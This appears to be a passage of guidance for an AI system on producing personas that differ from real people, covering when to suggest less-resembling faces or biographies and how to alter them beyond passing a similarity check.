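A persona that looks less like the real person is worth suggesting whenever the user would lose little by the change. For example, a company that needs a friendly face for a training video doesn't need one that looks like its receptionist. The case for suggesting a change is stronger when the real person is a private individual or the subject is shameful or dangerous, and strongest when the audience includes people who know that person.

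For a picture, the assistant can ask the image tool to compare the new face with the reference and try again if the two look more alike than strangers usually do. Passing that check isn't enough, so the assistant should also change the hair, build or expression, and start from a fresh description instead of adjusting the same portrait until it passes. A biography also needs more than one change. If the assistant changes a nurse's name but keeps her ward, her children and the date of her accident, the persona is still very close to the real person.

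Sometimes the user wants the resemblance, as the comedian does, or as a woman might who wants her late husband's voice in a private recording for their children. Offering these users a more distant persona would be a polite way of refusing them. It is more honest for the assistant to decide whether the resemblance is acceptable and tell the user its decision.
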